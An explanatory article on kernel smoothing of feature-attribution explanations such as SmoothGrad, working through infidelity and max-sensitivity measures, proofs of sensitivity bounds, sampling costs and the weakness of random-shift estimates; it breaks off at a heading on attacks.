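# Kernel smoothing of explanations: when averaging over nearby inputs lowers both sensitivity and infidelity

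## What do sensitivity and infidelity measure, and why might they conflict?

Kernel smoothing of explanations takes an existing method for explaining a model's predictions and replaces its explanation at one input with a weighted average of its explanations at nearby inputs. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) described the technique in general form and argued that it can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful to the model. They defined an exact measure of each quality, and at first sight, improving an explanation on one measure would seem to make it worse on the other.

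The explanations here are feature attributions. A model f takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image or the entries on a loan application, and returns a single number f(x), such as its score for the label "cat". An attribution Φ(f, x) is a vector with one importance score per input feature for that prediction. For images, people usually view the scores as a heat map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to the different comparisons the methods make, rather than to errors in any of them. Because there are no known correct scores to check an attribution against, researchers are interested in measures that require only the model and the explanation.

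### The explanations that smoothing starts from

The experiments on smoothing repeatedly use four methods. The simplest is the gradient, which scores each feature by the partial derivative of f with respect to it, or how fast the output rises as that feature increases. It is misleading where the output has levelled off. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is 0.034.

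*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which get around this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x₀ (often an all-black image) to x, then multiplying the average by x − x₀. The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness. Guided backpropagation also starts from the gradient, but on the backward pass it discards negative gradient signals at each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. SHAP, which comes from game theory, scores each feature by the average change it makes when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. KernelSHAP, the version used in the 2019 experiments, estimates those averages by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs on partly masked inputs.

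These scores come in two kinds, and mixing them up spoils any comparison. Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate local attributions, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes around x, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. To get from a local score to a global one, multiply it by the input minus the baseline. Suppose a model prices a flat at 3,000 euros per square metre plus 10,000 euros per balcony. The local scores are 3,000 and 10,000, with the balcony on top. For a flat of 80 square metres with one balcony, against a baseline of zeros, the global scores are 240,000 and 10,000, and the order flips. Yeh and colleagues therefore compare local scores only with local scores and global with global. (Much of the literature also uses "local" for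 any explanation of a single prediction. All four methods are local in that sense.)

### Infidelity: does the explanation predict what the model does?

Infidelity treats the scores as a forecast. Let I be a random change to the input, the test perturbation. Then

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[ (IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Infidelity measures how poorly an explanation predicts the fall in a model's output when a perturbation I is subtracted from the input x. The predicted fall is IᵀΦ(f, x), which multiplies each feature's score by the amount removed from that feature and sums the results. Infidelity is the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, averaged over many randomly drawn perturbations, so lower is better. Because it is in squared units of the model's output, doubling every output and every score quadruples it, which makes raw values hard to compare between models.

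Infidelity grew out of a test by Ancona and colleagues, who set subsets of features to a reference value and correlated the resulting drops in output with the summed scores of those features. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a mean squared error, which is easier to optimise, and allowed any random perturbation. Infidelity captures one of several meanings of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) class it as a test of correspondence between scores and observed changes, and prove that it can rank two explanations in the opposite order from tests that only check whether the top features matter.

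Sarpong and Commey use a product of two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at x = (1, 1), as a running example that is simple enough to score by hand. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) here. Integrated gradients from the baseline x₀ = (0, 0) give (½, ½), because the gradient grows linearly from zero along the line from x₀ to x and averages half its final size. Local and global scores are equal at this input because x − x₀ is (1, 1).

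Suppose the test perturbation sets the first feature, the second, or both to zero, each with probability one third. The product falls by 1 in every case, from 1 to 0. The gradient predicts falls of 1, 1 and 2, so its infidelity is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. Integrated gradients predicts falls of ½, ½ and 1, so its infidelity is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6, half the gradient's.

If the perturbation is faint noise instead of removal, with I₁ and I₂ independent Gaussian variables of mean zero and standard deviation σ, the true fall in output becomes I₁ + I₂ − I₁I₂. The gradient misses only the last term, so its infidelity is σ⁴. Integrated gradients also give half the correct slope for each input, so their infidelity is σ²/2 + σ⁴. At σ = 0.1, infidelity is 0.0001 for the gradient and 0.0051 for integrated gradients. This reverses the earlier ranking, although the model and the explanations are the same, so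 infidelity figures can only be interpreted alongside the perturbation used to compute them.

Yeh and colleagues discuss several perturbations, of which three matter most:

- A fixed baseline, I = x − x₀. This poses a single question, and any explanation whose scores account for the whole fall from x to x₀ answers it perfectly. In the product example every pair of scores that sums to 1 has zero infidelity, including (7, −6). Completeness on its own is a weak demand.
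- A noisy baseline, I = x − (x₀ + ε), with ε a random vector of mean zero. The forecast now has to hold for a cloud of reference points, which rules out most of the lucky answers. The 2019 experiments use it for local scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.
- Square patches, for images. The perturbation removes a randomly placed square of pixels. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels tests little, because the surviving neighbours carry nearly the same information. They use patches for global scores, with sides of 1 to 10 pixels on MNIST and 10 to 30 on the photographs of ImageNet.

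### Max-sensitivity: does the explanation hold still?

If two nearly identical inputs get nearly the same prediction and very different explanations, a user has reason to distrust both explanations. Max-sensitivity puts a number on this:

SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = the maximum of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input x is replaced by any input y within distance r. In practice, researchers check only a random sample of these inputs, so published figures are lower bounds on the true maximum. For the product model, the gradient at y is (y₂, y₁). Under Euclidean distance, it changes by exactly as much as the input does, so its max-sensitivity is r. Integrated gradients in their local form, without the final multiplication, give (y₂/2, y₁/2), so their max-sensitivity is r/2. With r = 0.1, the two values are 0.1 and 0.05.

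That difference is purely one of scale, because halving an explanation's scores also halves its sensitivity. To guard against this in their tests, Yeh and colleagues normalise each explanation to unit length before measuring sensitivity and scale it optimally before measuring infidelity. On the product model, this correction removes every difference found so far, because (1, 1) and (½, ½) point the same way. Both explanations then have a max-sensitivity of about 0.07 at r = 0.1 and an infidelity of 1/9 under feature removal.

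Both measures perturb the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) calls infidelity's test perturbations "significant" and max-sensitivity's shifts "insignificant". In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a referee objected that the introduction never defines these terms and that the two perturbations differ in concept. The objection is fair, and size is a poor guide to the difference, as the faint Gaussian noise above shows. It is more useful to distinguish the measures by what gets recomputed. For infidelity, the explanation stays fixed at x while the model runs on the altered input, and the explanation should predict the result. For max-sensitivity, the explanation is recomputed at the shifted input and should stay much the same, and the model's output does not appear in the formula.

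The same referee asked why anyone should prefer max-sensitivity to an older measure, the local Lipschitz constant proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). This constant is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the size of the shift in the input. The two measures are closely related, since max-sensitivity is never more than r times the Lipschitz constant. Yeh and colleagues say the main advantage of max-sensitivity is that random sampling estimates it robustly, but the referee could not see why sampling would fail for other measures.

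A better reason is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which can be built from a single ReLU and a sum. At (1, 0.95) the gradient is (1, 0), and across the line x₁ = x₂, about 0.035 away, it is (0, 1). The jump has length √2 ≈ 1.41, so the Lipschitz ratio is 1.41/0.035, or about 40. At (1, 0.999) the ratio is about 2,000. It grows without limit as the input nears the border, and a sampled estimate of it depends heavily on how close to the border the nearest sample on the other side lands. Max-sensitivity at r = 0.1 is 1.41 in both cases, and it stays finite whenever the scores are bounded. However, it doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual drift of equal size, and it depends on r.

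The name no longer always refers to the same quantity. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of integrated gradients, reports a "Max Sensitivity" computed by normalising the explanations and then dividing their change by the size of the shift, which is again a Lipschitz-type ratio. Its figures are therefore on a different scale from the 2019 ones.

### The apparent conflict

An explanation that returns the same vector for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but carries no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues point this out themselves. In the product example, scores of (0, 0) everywhere imply no change in the output and have an infidelity of 1 under feature removal, three times the gradient's. Other constant explanations can have low infidelity at a particular input by chance. The constant (1, 1) equals the gradient at x = (1, 1), so it has the same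 infidelity there. At (3, 3), where the gradient is (3, 3), the constant's infidelity under noise with σ = 0.1 is 0.0801, while the gradient's is still 0.0001.

Another referee took the opposite view. Fidelity and sensitivity looked "highly correlated" to this referee, with sensitivity the weaker measure because it ignores the model's outputs, so improving both together seemed close to trivial. A constant explanation is a sufficient counterexample, since it has zero sensitivity but can have arbitrarily high infidelity. The referee is right that sensitivity ignores the model's outputs, though, and this is why the two measures can conflict, since sensitivity counts justified and spurious changes in an explanation alike.

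In x₁x₂, the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other, so an explanation that stayed the same as the input changed would be wrong. Yeh and colleagues concede that some changes in an explanation are justified. A model may itself be sensitive, and its gradient, which measures that sensitivity, may well vary faster than the model does. Making such an explanation less sensitive could push it towards an uninformative constant. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), which treats low sensitivity and "attributional robustness" as the same property, similarly notes that other scores for it, which compare the top-ranked features or the rank order of all features, may penalise changes in an explanation unfairly.

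Sarpong and Commey still list this trade-off as the main limitation of max-sensitivity in their survey's table of evaluation metrics, although elsewhere they describe stability and fidelity as "not strictly opposed".

The maximum of two features gives some reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable. A small step across the line x₁ = x₂ flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but barely changes the output. Neither gradient describes the function well near that line, where a small change in the inputs can switch which feature determines the output. This sensitivity looks like a defect of the explanation, whereas the gradual change in the gradient of x₁x₂ is information about the model. Can a procedure that uses only the explanations at nearby inputs reduce the defect without losing that information, or must every reduction in sensitivity make the explanation less faithful?

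## How does the smoothing procedure work, and what does it add to SmoothGrad?

In symbols, the weighted average that replaces the explanation at x is

Φ_k(f, x) = ∫ Φ(f, z) k(x, z) dz.

Here Φ is the base explanation, z ranges over possible inputs, and the kernel k(x, z) is the weight on the explanation at z when x is the input to explain. The weights are never negative and have a total of one. (Yeh and colleagues leave out this normalisation when they state their theorems, although an earlier formula in the same paper divides by the total weight. Without it, a kernel could inflate or shrink every score.)

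A kernel with total weight one is also a probability distribution, so sampling can estimate the integral:

1. Choose a kernel, for instance one that is uniform over all inputs whose features each lie within 0.2 of those of x.
2. Draw n neighbours z₁, …, zₙ from it.
3. Run the base explanation on each neighbour, always for the same output of the model. If x is a cat and the model happens to label one neighbour a dog, that neighbour's explanation is still for the "cat" score.
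4. Average the n vectors feature by feature.

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) across the line x₁ = x₂, and the input (1, 0.95) is just short of that line. With the uniform kernel of radius 0.2, about 62% of neighbours lie on the same side as the input and 38% on the other, so the smoothed gradient is (0.62, 0.38). Each component is the share of neighbours where that feature is larger. The gradient of the product x₁x₂ changes at a constant rate, so the neighbours' deviations cancel and the smoothed gradient at (1, 1) is still (1, 1). In these two cases, averaging softens the spurious flip in the maximum's gradient and preserves the justified change in the product's gradient.

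Yeh and colleagues call the procedure a meta-algorithm because one of its inputs is another algorithm. None of the four steps depends on how the base explanation computes its scores. But the features must be numbers for which a small shift makes sense, which rules out categories such as a loan applicant's type of employment.

### Where the averaging came from

The idea began with gradient heat maps of image classifiers, which tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that mean nothing to a viewer. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, acknowledged that these pixels might really matter to the network, but conjectured that the speckle appears because the derivative of the class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they gradually moved one image towards a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, a change invisible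 to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

If that is typical, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradients nearby, and a local average should be more informative. SmoothGrad therefore adds Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level τ of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, but note that the best level varies by image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

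The SmoothGrad researchers based all of these findings on visual inspection, because they regarded quantitative evaluation as an unsolved problem. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the gradient or integrated gradients. They could not explain why the benefit was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They conceded that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

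*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) credits SmoothGrad with a second purpose, correcting gradients where the output has levelled off. Smilkov and colleagues leave that problem to methods such as integrated gradients, and smoothing does little to correct it. For the curve 1 − e^(−5x), which has nearly levelled off at x = 1, averaging over inputs within 0.2 of that point raises the gradient only from 0.034 to 0.040.

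### What the 2019 version generalises

SmoothGrad is Φ_k with the gradient as base explanation and a Gaussian kernel. Yeh and colleagues free up both choices.

The 2017 SmoothGrad paper already proposed applying the same averaging to any gradient-based method, and showed smoothed versions of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the change to the base explanation is smaller than it looks. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes SmoothGrad as an extension to other methods, not a standalone one. Yeh and colleagues extend the averaging from gradient-based explanations to any explanation, including those that only query the model's outputs. Their main comparison doesn't test this extension, because it smooths only the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and leaves KernelSHAP unsmoothed.

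The experiments do depart from the 2017 paper in their choice of kernel. The results labelled "SG" come from a uniform kernel of radius 0.2 with 200 samples, so none of them is for SmoothGrad as Smilkov and colleagues defined it, with Gaussian noise. This probably matters little. A uniform variable between −0.2 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.115, which is 11.5% noise if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the maximum of two features, a Gaussian kernel of that width gives the same result, (0.62, 0.38), to two decimals. Still, Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions a study should report, and the label "SG" doesn't show which one was used.

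Both kernels also produce invalid inputs. Symmetric noise pushes a fully black pixel below the valid range half the time, and most of an MNIST image is black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to SmoothGrad's maps, and reports that they make up as much as 12.62% of samples.

The larger contribution of Yeh and colleagues (2019) is to prove separate bounds on the max-sensitivity and infidelity of Φ_k, for a general base explanation and kernel.

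### Smoothing the gradient means differentiating a smoothed model

When the base explanation is the signed gradient, there is an exact account of what averaging does. It requires a shift-invariant kernel, one whose weights depend only on the difference z − x, so that the noise ε = z − x has the same distribution at every input. Define the smoothed model f_k(x) = E[f(x + ε)], which averages the model's outputs over the same neighbours. Then

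Φ_k(f, x) = E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_k(x).

The middle step can swap the derivative and the average because the noise distribution does not change with x, so averaging the gradients of f gives the gradient of f_k. Yeh and colleagues mention this in an appendix, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves it for Gaussian noise. The function f_k is the convolution of f with the noise density. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes convolution as a generalised moving average.

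With a uniform kernel of radius r and a single feature, the identity gives a smoothed gradient of (f(x + r) − f(x − r))/(2r), which is the slope of the line joining the outputs at the two ends of the interval. This is why smoothing did so little for the levelled-off curve above, which is nearly flat from 0.8 to 1.2.

Smoothing also removes the kinks of ReLU networks. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) reviews the result that convolving any Lipschitz function (one whose slope is bounded) with a Gaussian makes it differentiable. The smoothed function's gradient can be written in terms of f's outputs alone, as E[ε f(x + ε)]/τ², so SmoothGrad can be computed without differentiating the model.

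The smoothed gradient is also the slope of the linear function that best fits f over a region around x, whereas the plain gradient is the slope at x. This follows from a result about a variant of LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study C-LIME, a simplified variant that fits a linear model by least squares to f's outputs at Gaussian samples around x. They prove that its coefficients equal SmoothGrad's scores with unlimited samples.

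SmoothGrad sets τ based on the range of pixel values. If this range is computed separately for each image, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* describes, the kernel varies slightly from image to image and is not quite shift-invariant. The identity then holds for each image with its own smoothed model.

### Where the identity breaks down

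Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, so its output is not always the gradient of f. For f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0) because the signal arriving at the second ReLU is negative. Neither result changes within a radius of 0.2, so averaging guided backpropagation over that region does not correct its error. The average is still (1, 0), while the gradient of the smoothed model is (1, −1).

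The identity also fails for integrated gradients, though less obviously. Each neighbour has its own straight path from the baseline x₀, so the noise is zero at the baseline and reaches full size only at the neighbour. Explaining f_k directly would mean full-sized noise all along the path. Smoothing also disturbs completeness. Each neighbour's global scores sum to f(z) − f(x₀), so their average sums to f_k(x) − f(x₀) rather than f(x) − f(x₀). For the maximum of two features at (1, 0.95), with a radius of 0.2, f_k(x) is about 1.045 and f(x) is 1, so the sum of the smoothed scores is about 0.045 too high.

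Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. On MNIST, the sign is informative because the digits are always white. Taking absolute values after averaging only changes how the map displays ∇f_k, but taking them before averaging computes a different quantity, the typical steepness of f around x.

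The average of signed gradients can differ greatly from the average of their absolute values. For f(x) = |x| at zero, the gradient is −1 on one side and +1 on the other, so the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 1. If a derivative is pure Gaussian noise around zero, its signed average shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the average of its absolute values settles at about 0.8 standard deviations. Averaging absolute gradients therefore cannot cancel the fluctuations that motivated SmoothGrad. It also discards the signs, which the infidelity measure uses to predict whether the output rises or falls.

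### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, claim that "SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They write each noisy gradient as a Taylor series around x and then average. The odd-order noise terms vanish because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which leaves

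Φ_k(f, x) ≈ ∇f(x) + (τ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²∇f(x)/∂xⱼ² + terms in τ⁴, τ⁶ and so on.

The first term is the original gradient, and the others contain only higher derivatives of f. Since no term corresponds to a smoothed gradient, Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad works by adding higher-order information. They conjecture that these higher derivatives may be related to what makes an explanation reasonable.

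The algebra is sound for a smooth model, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The series is the Taylor expansion of ∇f_k, so the higher-order terms together are the smoothing. For example, let f(x) = sin(ωx)/ω, whose gradient is cos(ωx). Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies that gradient by e^(−ω²τ²/2). At τ = 0.1, the gradient keeps 98% of its height for a slow wave with ω = 2 and 14% for a fast one with ω = 20, as expected from smoothing. For the fast wave, the series for this factor is 1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 − …, which converges to 0.135. The first term gives the unsmoothed gradient, and adding all the later terms gives the smoothed one, although no single term looks like smoothing.

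Seo and colleagues are right about a narrower point. SmoothGrad mixes in how f bends near x, so it doesn't give a cleaner estimate of the derivative at x. It also leaves the gradient of f itself as jagged as before.

ReLU networks are a harder problem for the series because it assumes that f has several continuous derivatives. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, all derivatives beyond the first are zero, and at the borders they don't exist. For the maximum of two features at (1, 0.95), every term after the first disappears and the series gives (1, 0), even though the true average is close to (0.62, 0.38). In a footnote, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable and rely on results showing that networks can approximate any smooth function. But two functions that are close in value can have very different derivatives. For example, the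 second derivative of softplus, a common smooth substitute for ReLU, grows without limit at the bend as softplus is made to fit ReLU more tightly. The convolution identity doesn't have this problem, since *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* assumes only a locally Lipschitz function. Seo and colleagues also concede that computing their series directly is intractable, so they could not test it numerically.

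### Sampling error and cost

The discussion so far assumes an exact average. When the average is estimated from n independent samples, each score has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of that score across the neighbourhood. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. Going from the 50 samples used in the 2017 paper to the 200 used in the 2019 paper reduces the standard error from 14% of s to 7%.

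Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole vector. If the gradient is never longer than G, then

n ≥ C (G/e)² ln(d/δ)

samples keep the error below e with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of features and C is a constant they leave unspecified. Their proof handles the features one at a time and, as written, appears to need d times as many samples. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on how far a function of independent samples strays from its mean, repairs this when applied to the length of the error vector. It also removes d altogether: with 95% probability, the error is at most about 3.45 G/√n. An error below a tenth of G then takes about 1,200 samples, whether the input has two features or 150,000.

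In practice, fewer samples are usually enough than the guarantee requires. Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks, with ten units per hidden layer, on one simulated dataset and two real ones with 15 and 11 numerical features. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed after about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's explanations of neighbouring inputs stabilised by about 200. Image classifiers are much larger, so we can't assume these results apply to them.

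The guarantee also concerns absolute error, which can mislead where the fluctuations mostly cancel and leave a small smoothed gradient. The larger the fluctuations are relative to that gradient, the more samples it takes to estimate it to within a given percentage. At the peak of the fast wave above, the exact smoothed gradient is only 0.135, and 200 samples leave a standard error of 0.049, more than a third of that value. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the value would take about 2,600 samples.

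Another choice is whether to draw new noise for every input or reuse one set of noise vectors. This matters when measuring sensitivity, because fresh draws make two estimates differ even at the same input. For example, if the function is the maximum of two features and the input is (1, 0.95), two estimates using 200 uniform samples each typically differ by about 0.07. Raising the first feature by 0.01 changes the exact smoothed gradient by only about 0.03, so the sampling error would hide the real change. Max-sensitivity makes this worse because it takes the largest of many differences.

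Reusing the same noise removes the discrepancy. The estimate becomes a fixed function of the input that jumps by 1.41/200, or about 0.007, each time a sample crosses the line x₁ = x₂. But every input shares the same sampling error, so an explanation can look stable and still be inaccurate. Repeating the calculation with a second set of noise vectors is a quick way to check for this.

Smoothing takes n times as much computation as the base explanation. A plain gradient takes one gradient call, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the network, so its smoothed version takes 200 calls at the 2019 setting. Integrated gradients needs a call for each step along its path, so with 50 steps, a typical choice, its smoothed version takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 calls. Estimating the max-sensitivity of that smoothed version from 50 nearby inputs, as Yeh and colleagues do, requires 51 explanations,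 or 510,000 calls. Over their 50 test images, that comes to 25.5 million calls.

One can avoid much of this computation by drawing each neighbour together with one random point on its path and computing a single gradient there, instead of following the whole path. The average of these gradients still converges to the smoothed explanation in its local form. For a fixed number of gradient calls, it is also more accurate than using several random points on each neighbour's path, because gradients from the same path share that neighbour's noise.

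## Why does averaging lower sensitivity, and does it stop deliberate manipulation?

When an explanation jumps at one place, the jump affects only the neighbours close to that place, so the average over all neighbours changes by less. Theorem 4.1 of Yeh and colleagues makes this precise:

SENS(Φ_k, f, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS(Φ, f, z, r) k(x, z) dz.

The left-hand side is the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity at x. The right-hand side averages the base explanation's max-sensitivity over the neighbours z, using the kernel's weights.

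### The proof and its assumptions

Let u be any shift of the input with length at most r. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare the two averages. The smoothed explanation at x + u averages over neighbours of x + u. With a shift-invariant kernel, these are the neighbours of x, each moved by u and keeping its weight. The change in the smoothed explanation is therefore ∫ [Φ(f, z + u) − Φ(f, z)] k(x, z) dz, the average of the changes at the neighbours.
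2. Apply the triangle inequality. The length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths, so the change is no longer than ∫ ‖Φ(f, z + u) − Φ(f, z)‖ k(x, z) dz.
3. Let each neighbour have its own worst shift. Up to this point, one u applies to all neighbours. Choosing u separately for each z can only increase the total.
4. Recognise the result. The largest change at z over all shifts of length at most r is the base explanation's max-sensitivity at z, which gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

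Step 2 works only if no weight is negative. Weights of 2 and −1 on two neighbours add up to 1, but if the explanation changes by 1 at the first neighbour and by −1 at the second, the weighted sum changes by 3. A NeurIPS referee asked Yeh and colleagues to state this assumption.

Step 1 also needs the kernel to be shift-invariant, another condition the theorem doesn't state. Suppose an explanation is 0 for inputs below 0.3 and 1 above, r is 0.1, and the kernel has a radius of 0.1 at x = 0 but 0.4 at x = 0.1. Every neighbour of 0 stays below 0.3 when shifted by up to 0.1, so the right-hand side is zero. The smoothed explanation still rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.1, because the wider kernel includes inputs above 0.3. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range also breaks shift-invariance, because the noise on a black pixel then differs from the noise on a grey one.

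The theorem applies to raw scores, but the 2019 experiments scale every explanation to unit length before measuring sensitivity, which can break the guarantee. For f(x) = |x| and a uniform kernel of radius 0.2, the smoothed gradient is 0.25 at x = 0.05 and −0.25 at x = −0.05. Scaling turns these into 1 and −1, so with r = 0.1 the max-sensitivity at 0.05 is 2. The base gradient's max-sensitivity is 2 at half of the neighbours and 0 at the rest. These average 1, below the smoothed gradient's 2, so the inequality fails. This happens when the smoothed scores almost cancel, which is probably less common with thousands of features because the scores for all of them would have to do so at once.

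### Sensitivity can rise at a particular input

The theorem compares the smoothed explanation at x with the base explanation at points around x, not at x itself. The simplest case is a single ReLU, f(x) = max(x, 0), whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. With a uniform kernel of radius 0.2, the smoothed gradient is the share of neighbours above zero. It rises linearly from 0 at x = −0.2 to 1 at x = 0.2, a slope of 2.5, so shifting x by 0.1 changes it by at most 0.25.

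| Distance from the kink | Max-sensitivity of the gradient (r = 0.1) | Max-sensitivity of the smoothed gradient | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing spreads one large jump in the gradient over a wider area. At the kink, this cuts the max-sensitivity to a quarter. At a distance of 0.15 from the kink, the plain gradient does not change, because no shift of 0.1 reaches the kink, but the smoothed gradient changes by up to 0.25 because it includes points on the other side.

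The first row also shows that the theorem's limit can be loose. Half of the neighbours lie within 0.1 of the kink, so the limit is 0.5. But a single shift can move neighbours across the kink from only one side, while step 3 of the proof counts those on both sides.

The theorem implies that smoothing can't raise the highest max-sensitivity over all inputs, because an average never exceeds its largest term. Smoothing also can't raise the total max-sensitivity over all inputs. In the ReLU example, the area under the max-sensitivity curve falls from 0.2 to 0.125.

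Real inputs, however, are not spread evenly. If every input in a dataset lay 0.15 from a kink, smoothing would raise the sensitivity of all of them. Large networks have so many kinks that most inputs are probably close to several, which favours smoothing. On the image models that Yeh and colleagues tested, smoothing lowered average measured sensitivity for almost every base explanation and raised it for none.

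### A limit set by the smoothing width

Theorem 4.1 helps little if the base explanation is unstable throughout the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues give a limit for SmoothGrad that does not depend on the base explanation's sensitivity. They claim that if the gradient is never longer than G, a shift in the input changes the exact smoothed gradient by at most G/(2τ) times the length of the shift. Doubling the smoothing width τ would halve this limit, which does not depend on the number of features.

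The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Its gradient is −1 or 1, so G is 1. Its smoothed gradient is the probability that a noisy copy of x is positive minus the probability that it is negative. At zero, the slope of the smoothed gradient is twice the peak height of the Gaussian density, 2/(τ√(2π)), or about 0.80/τ, which exceeds the claimed limit of 0.50/τ.

The error is in a lemma in the appendix. The proof bounds the change in the average by G times ∫|p − q|, where p and q are the two probability densities being compared. It then treats this integral as the total variation distance and applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on that distance. But in the form of the inequality that Agarwal and colleagues use, total variation is half the integral. Restoring the missing factor of two gives a bound of G/τ. Computing the overlap of the two Gaussians exactly,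 instead of using Pinsker's inequality, improves this to 0.80 G/τ. The example of |x| attains that value, so no smaller constant can work. The theorem's main conclusion still holds, because the corrected bound shrinks in proportion to 1/τ and does not depend on the number of features.

Even with the corrected constant, this improves on the plain gradient. For max(x₁, x₂), the ratio of the gradient's change to the size of the input shift has no upper limit near the line x₁ = x₂. Gaussian smoothing with τ = 0.115 keeps the ratio below about 5 everywhere.

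But the limit of 0.80 G/τ per unit of shift is useful only for shifts shorter than 2.5τ, because two vectors no longer than G can never differ by more than 2G. The robustness experiments of Agarwal and colleagues stay well inside this range. They smooth with τ = 1, which puts the threshold at 2.5, and compare the explanation of each test input with those of ten random neighbours, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1. On their dataset with 15 features, a typical shift is about 0.39 long.

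### Random shifts miss the worst case

Yeh and colleagues allow much larger shifts, because their max-sensitivity lets every feature change by up to 0.1 at once. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Euclidean length of such a shift can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. With their kernel, which has a standard deviation of about 0.115 per pixel, the Lipschitz limit stops being useful once the shift is longer than about 0.29.

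They estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random shifts, but random shifts are a poor way to find the worst shift in high dimensions. Suppose a model contains a ReLU that switches on when the average brightness of the 784 pixels passes a threshold, and that the gradient changes there by a vector of length 1. Random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel in the average, so shifts of up to 0.1 per pixel typically change it by only 0.002, and kernel noise of up to 0.2 per pixel typically changes it by 0.004. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes the average by 0.1.

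When an image's average brightness is 0.0036 below the threshold, at least one of 50 random shifts crosses the threshold with a probability of 87%, so random sampling usually finds the plain gradient's true max-sensitivity of 1. For the smoothed gradient, about 19% of the noisy copies of the original image are above the threshold. The most effective of 50 random shifts typically raises this to about 60%, for a measured sensitivity of 0.4. Brightening every pixel raises it to 100%, so the true max-sensitivity is 0.8. Smoothing therefore appears to remove 60% of the sensitivity when it removes only 20%.

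Farther from the threshold, random sampling misses the sensitivity entirely. If the image is 0.05 below the threshold, random shifts give a measured sensitivity of zero for both explanations, although the true value is 1 for both. Smoothing averages over random noise, so it is best at removing the instability that random sampling finds. Low measured sensitivity is therefore good evidence that ordinary noise won't change an explanation much, but weak evidence that the explanation will withstand someone searching for a harmful shift.

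### Attacks on smoothed explanations

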